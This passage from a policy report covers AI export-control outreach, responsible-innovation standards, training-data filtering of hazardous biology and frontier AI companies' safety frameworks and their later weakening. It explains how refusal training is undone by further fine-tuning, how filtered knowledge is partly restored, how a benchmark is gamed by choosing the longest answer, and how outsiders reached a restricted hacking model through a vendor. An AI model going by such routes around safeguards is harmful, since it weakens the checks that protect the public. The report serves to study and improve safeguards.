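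Outreach has had some reported successes. At a workshop in 2024, American cloud laboratories said that working with the authorities had helped them vet customers and secure experiments better, though these companies have an interest in appearing responsible. A Canadian government evaluation in 2014 found that raising awareness was a more cost-effective way to get laboratories and others to comply with biosecurity rules. AI outreach may be less efficient, because officials can identify the laboratories that handle dangerous organisms more easily than they can identify everyone who can adapt a downloaded model.

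Brockmann and colleagues also describe ways to find and attract newcomers. Officials can survey the industry, or audit one company and follow its transactions to others they have never contacted. Some governments send export control staff to biosecurity events, where they meet scientists who would not attend an export control conference. The equivalent for AI would be to attend machine-learning conferences. Start-ups are more likely to come to outreach events if they can get answers about their own business. Universities can train researchers in export controls before they leave to found a company.

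Outreach can also make prosecution easier. In many countries, prosecutors in a criminal case must show that the exporter broke the law intentionally. A company that has met with officials can't easily claim that it didn't know the rules. However, this might give a nervous start-up a reason to avoid such meetings.

### The burden on small institutions

Compliance takes time from people who have other work. Héau finds that many universities lack the money and staff for export controls, and that new research-security policies will add to the work. These policies aim to protect research from unwanted transfers, foreign interference and misuse. By January 2025 at least eight European countries had adopted one or were preparing to. In the United States, COGR, AAU and APLU, three associations of research universities and institutions, say that their members spend substantially on compliance experts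 and training for academic staff. A small college or a company with five employees can't afford to do that.

Small companies asked Boulanin and colleagues for checklists, self-assessments and simple ways to screen customers. These would help with routine tasks such as checking a name against a sanctions list, but less with deciding whether model weights are "required" for a listed weapon, which can take an expert in both the technology and the law. Universities can share such experts through bodies like the European Export Control Association for Research Organizations, which several institutions in Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands founded. Governments could also pay for a shared adviser, since they benefit from compliance too.

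### Lost collaboration

Some researchers fear that security rules will discourage useful work with foreign colleagues. In Sweden, 70% of scientific publications in 2021 had a co-author based abroad. Héau reports that the authorities can take from several days to several months to decide on a licence or answer a question, which may be too long for a group with a conference deadline.

Vague advice may be more damaging than delay. When the European Commission asked for views on its research-security plans in December 2023, 35 of the responses came from universities, research institutes and their associations. Most seemed to accept the main principles, but several criticised the plans. One complaint was that existing guidelines "fail to consider the risks of non-cooperation". Héau warns that institutions that don't understand the rules may refuse harmless projects to be safe, and that others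 may ignore guidance they find too complicated.

Good outreach should reduce both problems. The European Commission tells researchers that many of their activities need no licence, and a university that knows this can approve those activities quickly. Germany's licensing authority explains that export controls apply to academics but aim to prevent misuse, not to restrict research or censor its results. Such assurances are convincing only if officials also answer specific questions promptly.

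### Suspicion by nationality

Another concern is that universities will treat foreign staff and students as risks because of their passports. China Observers' *Guardians of Knowledge* notes that the EU's approach to research security names no country but is mainly about China. Norway and Sweden name China, Iran and Russia. In early 2025 the Dutch government was preparing compulsory screening for foreign researchers and students in particularly sensitive fields.

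The best-known American example is the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022 to counter economic espionage. Prosecutors charged several academics, often over undisclosed links with China, and some of the cases collapsed. When the department ended the programme, it acknowledged a harmful perception that it treated people with ties to China differently. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities and reported in 2023 that many were considering leaving the country or avoiding federal grant applications because they were afraid. The survey measured feelings and intentions at one time, so it can't show how much the programme changed them. But the same researchers found that more Chinese-origin scientists were moving back to China, based on the affiliations on published papers.

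The China Initiative was a series of criminal cases, so its results are a poor measure of training sessions. But researchers may not see the difference so clearly when the agents who visit their university work for BIS's enforcement office. Brockmann and colleagues find that outreach works best when both sides feel comfortable sharing their concerns. A scientist who fears investigation is less likely to ask an agent about a doubtful project, so suspicion also makes outreach less effective.

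One remedy is to ask everyone the same questions about what they will share, with which institution and for what purpose. European universities can largely do this, because the EU regulation doesn't restrict what foreigners may use on campus, although national rules and sanctions sometimes do. American universities have less freedom because the deemed-export rule depends on nationality. They have to ask about nationality when someone will work with controlled technology, but they can limit the question to those projects.

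### How far outreach can reach

BIS started with twenty institutions and planned to invite more, but its agents have no similar access to universities in Beijing or to a programmer working alone in a country without export controls. Boulanin and colleagues add that most supporting material from civil society is in English and rarely connects AI research with international security.

International programmes can widen outreach somewhat. The SIPRI and UNODA project brought in students and professors from around the world. Germany runs the Wiesbaden Process for industry and the Erlangen Initiative for universities and research institutes. Both are series of meetings that support a UN Security Council resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. Both could include more AI developers, but they still depend on governments and institutions that want to cooperate.

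Even a researcher who is willing to comply may not get a clear answer, because governments interpret the tests for software and technology differently. SIPRI recommends that governments publish how they apply these tests to algorithms, training data and models. Until they do, export control officers in two EU countries could carefully follow their national guidance and still give the same AI group opposite advice.

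## What do responsible-innovation standards ask, and do they change what is built?

Responsible-innovation standards ask developers to look for harmful uses of their work and, before release, to change the design or limit who gets it. Most prescribe a procedure and leave the result to the developer, so a company can follow one carefully and still release a dangerous model. Some design changes do work, at least in experiments. For example, removing hazardous material from training data, which researchers have studied closely, can keep certain knowledge out of a language model even after its weights are public, when an export licence is generally no longer required.

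### From spotting a risk to changing the design

René von Schomberg, a philosopher who worked for the European Commission, wrote a frequently cited definition of responsible innovation. He describes it as an open process in which innovators and the rest of society respond to one another, so that new products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable.

Boulanin and colleagues (2025) explain that, in practice, developers identify the risks and benefits of their work, estimate how likely and how large each one is, and use the results to guide or limit the design. Developers repeat this throughout the life of the technology.

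A group that trains a model to coordinate drones, for example, would list who might misuse it, then judge how much the model adds to what those people can already do. If the risk seemed serious, the group could add geofencing, which keeps a drone out of protected areas. It could also publish its method without some details, or release a less capable version of the model.

Some developers have taken such steps. Boston Dynamics found its own way to detect when someone has put a weapon on one of its robot dogs. A well-known paper on how AI for drug discovery could be misused gives only the general logic of its experiment. The public website for AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein shapes, doesn't accept certain viral proteins, according to *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper about another biological model.

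Estimating the risk is often the hardest part, because experts disagree. When SIPRI and UNODA surveyed a small group, nine of 14 respondents thought generative AI had introduced new kinds of digital threat, but only three of 11 thought the same of physical threats. AI researchers tend to worry that models make biological weapons easier to design, while biosecurity experts more often reply that an attacker also needs money, practical skill and a motive. A developer's estimate may therefore depend on which experts it consults.

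Developers also have to repeat the process because they guess wrong about how people will misuse their models. Before releasing GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI tested mainly for malware and misleading political content. It didn't expect people to use the models for spam about dubious medical products or for racist role-play.

### What the main instruments require

In its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. These functions have 72 subcategories, according to *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* (2026), an unsigned online guide. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI adds 12 risks, including access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

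Two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, much as older ISO standards do for quality and information security. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has a standard for turning people's values into design requirements and another for measuring a system's effects on human well-being.

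The G7 code of conduct has 11 recommendations for developers of advanced AI. Several concern safety and security, while others cover labelling AI-generated content or working on problems such as climate change. UNODA's 2025 handbook, written by the same three researchers as that year's SIPRI study, focuses on international peace and security.

| Instrument | What it asks for | Who checks | Misuse and weapons |
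|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework (2023) | Identifying, measuring and managing risks | Nobody, because it is voluntary | The 2024 supplement includes CBRN information |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | A management system with risk and impact assessments | Independent auditors, if the organisation wants a certificate | Foreseeable misuse in general |
| IEEE 7000 (2021) and 7010 (2020) | Values as design requirements; measures of well-being | Mainly the organisation itself | Not a main subject |
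| G7 code of conduct (2023) | Eleven actions, from risk assessment to data protection | No enforcement, because it is voluntary | Includes CBRN weapons |
| UNODA handbook (2025) | Guidance on responsible innovation for people who work on AI | Nobody, because it is guidance | Its main subject |

In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues found that initiatives on responsible AI typically left out military risks. The G7 code and the NIST supplement have since included risks involving weapons of mass destruction, but military uses of AI go well beyond such weapons. NIST's list of 12 risks does not include the use of a model by a state's armed forces, for instance to choose targets.

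The 2020 study also suggested that responsible innovation could be less politicised than arms control talks, but that has not been true of the NIST framework. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST is revising the text but had not published a second version by May 2026. If the revision drops misinformation, a company could follow the framework without considering how its model might disrupt an election.

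### A certificate for the procedure

An auditor certifying a company under ISO/IEC 42001 checks that the company has an AI policy, gives people clear responsibilities, assesses risks and acts on its findings. The standard sets no limit on what a model can do. A company might find that its new model can attack office networks, record the finding, decide that the benefits outweigh the risk, and publish the weights. It could still keep its certificate if it followed its own procedure.

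Anthropic obtained this certificate in January 2025. It could not have settled the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5, which was about how much danger one jailbreak created in one model.

A standard for outcomes would set a test that the model itself has to pass. This has some of the same problems as a control list, because a developer can prepare for a published test, and a bad test gives false confidence. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found such a flaw in WMDP-Bio, a popular set of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

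Developers also have to agree on what counts as failure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out that it is hard to tell when a model "significantly" improves someone's ability to develop biological weapons. Until developers can define such limits, standards for procedures are easier to write.

### Does adoption change decisions?

In 2018, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, affects developers' decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that called for an ethical decision. Participants told to consider the code answered no differently from the rest. This suggests that giving developers a document is not enough to change what they decide. ISO/IEC 42001 may do better, because it has auditors and its risk assessment demands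 more work than a code of ethics does.

Companies are more positive about their own measures. Several, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Anthropic and Boston Dynamics, told SIPRI and UNODA they had detected or quickly stopped many forms of misuse. They also admitted they couldn't foresee every misuse, and that filters on a chatbot's answers often block harmless requests.

These accounts don't show what the companies would have done without a standard. Comparing certified companies with others wouldn't show this either, because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate. A better test would be to follow the same companies before and after they adopt a standard and count the models they redesign, delay or cancel.

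There is better evidence on whether particular design changes work once a developer decides to make them.

### Filtering a language model's training data

A language model learns by predicting the next word or part of a word in a huge collection of text. Developers usually deal with dangerous knowledge afterwards, by training the model to refuse certain questions. But the knowledge remains in the weights, and anyone who has them can usually undo the refusal training with a few hundred steps of further training. Filtering removes text containing such knowledge before training, so the model never learns from it.

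O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They built a filter with two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms from a blocklist. They had a language model compile this list from 24,453 scientific documents on sensitive biology. A document with fewer than two of the terms stays in the training data, and about 92% of documents passed in this way.
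2. A small AI classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those that it judges hazardous. This saves harmless biology papers that happen to contain the listed terms.

The classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used to train a model. The researchers compared a strong filter, which removed everything the blocklist flagged, with a weaker one that used the classifier in the last phase of training. The strong filter removed 8.4% of documents from the main phase and 9.4% from the last phase. The weaker filter removed 5% from the last phase.

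To test the models, O'Brien and colleagues discarded WMDP-Bio questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately, and the filtered models did about as well on it as random guessing. Their scores on unrelated subjects were not noticeably lower.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on text about the removed subjects. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as the best safeguards that developers add after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly weakened one of those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

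That is strong evidence for filtering as a safeguard on open weights, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the 550 billion the researchers trained each model on. They accept that someone who can run 100 steps of further training can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, since the WMDP data and questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers included a relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped prevent this. No combination of defences withstood both supplied documents and further training.

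Filtering seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. When other researchers removed abusive text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise knowledge to answer a question about virology but not to be abusive. They also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching models false information about biology, but this brought no clear benefit.

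Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, later made the filter more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a mostly harmless article can contain one hazardous passage. The models they trained, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a harmless substitute and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology.

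Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, and the filtered models were easier to train to refuse medical questions.

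It is uncertain whether this holds for the most capable models. Each of O'Brien's models took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token. A model trained with 10^26 operations, about 4,400 times as many, might work out some of the missing facts from other things it has learned, but this can't be tested on models as small as O'Brien's.

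### Biological models without certain viruses

Developers of biological models have used the same idea in products that scientists use. A genome language model learns from DNA much as a chatbot learns from text. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) presents one trained on 9 trillion DNA base pairs from every major branch of life. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals and plants. NVIDIA, which helped develop the model, lists the same exclusion for the earlier Evo. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed viral sequences and anything on an official US list of dangerous organisms and toxins.

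The exclusion weakened Evo 2's predictions about human viruses, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, an article on how to govern such models. ScienceBlog reports that on some tasks it did no better than chance. Evo 2's training data did include bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and *From prompts to genomes* notes that genome language models have designed working ones. ScienceBlog reports that 16 worked, about 5.6% of the designs researchers tested. The contrast suggests that a model's abilities depend heavily on what its developers train it on.

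Later tests found that the protection is limited once the weights are public. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, showed that further training could partly restore Evo 2's ability to make predictions about human viruses. The improvement was modest and left the model well behind a specialised tool, and they did not test whether it could design viruses. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested a wider range of abilities and concluded that current filtering may not be very effective on its own. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Princeton CITP's summary of the same research, reports that a filtered model may hold some relevant knowledge even before further training.

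*ViroBench* (2026) compared many biological models on classifying viruses and predicting their hosts. Training on varied viruses generally mattered more than model size. But the largest version of Evo 2 sometimes matched or beat models designed for viruses, and another model did well without any viral sequences in its training data. The paper suggests that this model learned from remnants of ancient viruses in the DNA of other organisms.

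Filtering may therefore work better for language models than for genome models. Removing a set of scientific papers can remove most of the text that explains a technique, but related genetic patterns occur in the DNA of many organisms. Scientists also share viral genomes openly for public health, so suitable data are easier to find than O'Brien and colleagues expect text about weapons to be.

Filtering also has a drawback for medicine, because a model that knows little about human viruses is less useful for designing vaccines. Black and colleagues point out that speed matters most during an epidemic. They propose tests that could show, with enough confidence, that a particular harm is absent or acceptably unlikely. If developers agreed on such tests, a standard could require a result as well as a procedure.

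### Does responsible innovation avoid the need for a list?

Boulanin and colleagues call responsible innovation "technology- and risk-agnostic", meaning that developers can apply the same steps to any kind of AI and any kind of danger. This is an advantage over a control list. A team can ask what its new model could do to a power grid without relying on a threshold that can go out of date, as BIS's threshold of 10^26 operations did, or waiting for dozens of governments to agree.

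But engineers tend to fall back on a list when they have to act. O'Brien and colleagues needed a blocklist to decide which documents to remove, and the developers of ESM3-open relied on a government list of dangerous organisms and toxins. These lists also become outdated. If scientists discover a new danger after a model's release, the developer can filter the next model's training data but can't remove anything from copies that people already have.

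Without a list, developers have to interpret general advice themselves. Boulanin and colleagues criticise the G7 code for giving little concrete guidance on which risks to put first, how to test for them, or what expertise a company needs.

Two other teams that worked on viral models show how much discretion this leaves developers. The developers of Protein Set Transformer judged the risk of misuse to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* included human pathogens and also judged the risk to be low, because its models analyse sequences and don't generate new ones. Both arguments are reasonable, but each team assessed its own work, and neither reached the same decision as the developers of Evo 2.

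Outsiders would struggle to check many such judgements. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that they cannot easily evaluate what a model can do if its training data are proprietary or under a state's control. A 2025 review of public statements by O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading language-model developers said they filtered their training data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they measured the effect.

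None of these standards restrains a developer who intends harm. A state that wants a model for its weapons programme won't remove the data that make the model useful. Filtering by a well-meaning developer can still hinder malicious users, which outreach and codes of conduct cannot do. But if those users can download an equally capable open-weight model that was trained without filtering, the developer gives up some useful abilities in its own model and prevents little harm.

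## How well do researchers and AI companies govern themselves?

Researchers and AI companies sometimes hold back risky work that they could legally publish or sell. Biologists once suspended a class of experiments for seven months, and in April 2026 Anthropic limited its best hacking model to selected organisations. But those who make voluntary promises can change them, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened theirs since early 2025, partly because of competitors. Self-restraint has delayed the spread of some dangerous abilities, but it cannot stop a developer that wants to publish.

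### What researchers have asked of one another

The usual precedent for self-governance is a 1975 meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Biologists had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked laboratories everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Berg later recalled that every laboratory observed the pause. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments and a continued ban on the riskiest.

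The agreement was voluntary only until 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, imposed similar rules on the scientists it funded. Even then, a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier before the agency had certified it, and had to destroy the clones. Asilomar also dealt only with accidents, since the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. AI researchers who want to repeat Asilomar have no single funder to enforce an agreement, and far more people can do the work.

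In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after outside researchers had studied the smaller ones. OpenAI hoped other developers would adopt staged release too, but no agreement required them to. One student built a copy but decided not to publish it. Two recent Brown University graduates published theirs in August, after training it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI's caution therefore delayed public access to a model of this size by about six months.

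Conferences can set requirements for every author who submits a paper. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, asked authors to include a statement of broader impact in each paper, covering possible harms and benefits. Authors could answer that the question didn't apply if their work was theoretical. Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all of the nearly 1,900 accepted papers and concluded that authors needed clearer guidance and better incentives. NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. Authors complete either one after finishing the research, and often after the paper is already online, so neither does much to stop a dangerous result from spreading.

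Scientists who design proteins with AI made more specific promises in March 2024. More than 90 signed at first, and others joined later. They agreed to evaluate the risks of their systems, report worrying research, and buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The last promise is well chosen, because a designed protein exists only as data until someone makes the DNA for it. It is also easy to keep, since many large suppliers already screen. The signatories set up no body to check compliance, and no audit has shown whether they have kept their promises. In early 2025 Epoch AI found safeguards in only about 3% of some 370 biological AI models, though that count covered the whole field, not just the signatories.

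### How a company's safety framework works

AI companies have gone further on paper. A safety framework is a company's plan for what to do as its models become more dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one before the revisions of 2026. Most frameworks work in roughly this way:

1. The company chooses some kinds of severe harm and describes, for each, an ability that would call for stronger protection. This is the capability threshold.
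2. It tests new models for that ability, ideally with tools and prompts that bring out the best the model can do.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, or the company can't rule this out, the company adds safeguards. Some limit misuse by customers, and others make the model weights harder to steal.
4. Senior staff decide whether the safeguards are good enough to continue.

| Framework | Thresholds | What follows |
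|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Company plans, public risk reports, and separate recommendations for the whole industry |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
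| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Critical capability levels for misuse, and for misalignment and AI research; tracked levels in some areas | Security and deployment measures, and a decision on whether the risk is acceptable |

OpenAI applied its framework to hacking in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a then-unreleased model. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI put Astra in isolated test environments, monitored everything it did as an agent, and paused any internal work that didn't yet meet the new security requirements.

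OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for halting further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could argue that it was specifying them and that Astra might not have reached that level. But OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the tests and decided what counted as compliance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post from 2025, had already criticized the sections on safeguards for not stating how confident the company must be that they work.

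Thresholds can also be hard to define. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one sign of automated research is that AI has helped to double the rate of progress. If progress normally multiplies the effective scale of training by 9 each year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), or two years' growth in one. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady overall rate wouldn't count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company reasoned that the trend might then continue without accelerating. This choice is defensible, but it lets AI take over much of the research before the threshold applies.

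Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which looks for AI abilities that could cause severe harm without extra protection, has a similar weakness. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomed the new tracked levels and a higher security standard but found the section on governance thin. It noted that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

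### Promises that companies have weakened

A framework is meant to bind a company later, when keeping the promise becomes expensive. Several companies have instead revised the promise:

| Date | Company | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped treating mass manipulation as a category of severe risk |
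| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the thieves its main security standard must stop |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its unconditional promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Limited fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

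Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI had removed a threshold for models that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI argued that this kind of risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that other policies could deal with it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi accepted that society would have to do part of the work but didn't think this excused OpenAI. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September.

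*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) linked the second change to commercial pressure. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even with these conditions, one careless competitor can now give OpenAI grounds to relax its safeguards.

Anthropic's change in February 2026 was the most important, because its promise had been the strictest. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For novel biological weapons, for example, it recommends that developers secure their weights well enough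 to resist most operations by leading state hackers, but it promises only that its own protections will be at least as strong as its existing ones and cover more kinds of use.

Anthropic's reason was that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It still promises to delay a model capable of automating AI research if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. In the first case, the promise ends if Anthropic loses its lead, and in the second, Anthropic must match its competitors' safety before it proceeds.

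Some revisions have made frameworks stronger. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Anthropic also sets public goals and reports on its progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a plan to build an internal system that would match or beat all the participants in its reward programme combined at finding jailbreaks. The company marked this goal complete in October, three months early. However, Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments, and the company itself judges whether it has met them.

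In a 2024 review that remains on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) also disclosed that it had breached its own rules by finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving basic techniques out of some of the tests. It judged the added risk minimal, and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. A longer interval may well allow better tests, but any company that finds its rule inconvenient can make this argument, and it can change a voluntary rule without anyone else's agreement.

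### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model was much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. This is the company's best-known act of restraint, but no law or government order required it, and neither did Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for hacking.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use. It wanted these organisations to find and repair flaws before attackers could get similar models.

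Outside tests supported the main claim. Britain's AISI gave Mythos Preview the same simulated network attack that it later gave Kimi K3. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever finished it. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure that the model had brought a practical gain in finding flaws.

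The restriction gave defenders a useful but short head start. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with strong safeguards. In late July, Moonshot published the weights of K3, which was much weaker at hacking but had also finished AISI's attack once. Glasswing's partners therefore kept only part of their advantage.

A limited release also depends on keeping unauthorised users out. Bloomberg reported in April that a small group of them had gained access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor. Anthropic had given its partners access over a network rather than the weights, so it could still watch for such use and cut it off.

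Another problem is that Anthropic, a private company, chose which partners would get the model early, and those left out had no right of appeal. Large American companies got it first, while a hospital or a foreign water company had to wait for its suppliers to repair their software. The choice makes sense if the aim is to repair widely used software quickly, but some of the partners are Anthropic's investors and suppliers.

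Other developers also base access on who the customer is. In February 2026 OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives security professionals who prove their identity models that refuse fewer hacking requests. In April it offered vetted defenders a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Since 2025 OpenAI has also required organisations to verify themselves with a government identity document before using some of its most advanced models in their own software. Google DeepMind gives the weights of AlphaFold 3 only to academics who apply for them.

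Such checks suit skills that both attackers and defenders need, because a company can refuse the general public without refusing everyone. They resemble the screening of buyers in export control, and they have similar gaps. A criminal can use someone else's account, and a verified engineer can later misuse the model. AlphaFold 3's weights are harder to protect than an online service, because Google can't take back a copy that a recipient passes on.

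### What independent scores show

Outsiders have tried to measure whether companies keep their promises. In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined over the next year. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the commitments, using what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only slightly above 50%.

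Companies scored worst on the commitment that matters most for proliferation, protecting unreleased model weights. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues could give credit only for public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to reveal its defences to thieves. A company that scored zero may therefore protect its weights in ways that outsiders can't confirm.

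At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and four others later made the same commitments. METR lists twelve published frameworks, compared with 20 signatories. The companies also promised that, in extreme cases, they wouldn't develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. That promise is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's refusal in 2026 to commit unilaterally to the safety level it recommends.

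Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would have scored 52%. Companies could therefore improve by copying one another, but almost half of what the researchers looked for was missing from all twelve.

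The newest broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is an advocacy group that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, but an independent panel of experts awards the grades (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). The panel uses public information and a survey of the companies. In July 2026 it graded nine companies on 37 indicators, on a scale where an A is worth 4.

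| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Overall grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.88 | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | D |
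| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | Not graded |

Only Meta's grade rose, while four companies' grades fell. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic did best on sharing information, with a B+, and worst on existential safety, which covers preparations for AI that could escape human control.

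These studies measure different things, but all reward disclosure. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades don't certify how safely any model performs in use. The grades also cover only nine developers, leaving out important ones such as Moonshot, which published K3.

### Why one company's restraint is unstable

A company that holds back a model loses sales, while everyone, including its competitors, benefits from the reduced danger. Voluntary restraint therefore tends to fail even when all the companies would prefer caution.

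Suppose companies A and B each have a new model that needs three more months of safety work. They compete for customers worth 10. If both wait or both release now, they share the customers equally. If only one releases now, it gets 9 and leaves 1 for the other. Each early release also costs each company 3 in expected damage, because a serious accident would turn the public and governments against the whole industry.

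| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A loses 2, B gets 6 |
| **A releases** | A gets 6, B loses 2 | Each loses 1 |

If B waits, A gets 6 by releasing and only 5 by waiting. If B releases, A loses 1 by releasing too and 2 by waiting. So A does better by releasing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore release and lose 1 each, when they could have had 5 each by waiting. The table doesn't include the harm to people outside the two companies.

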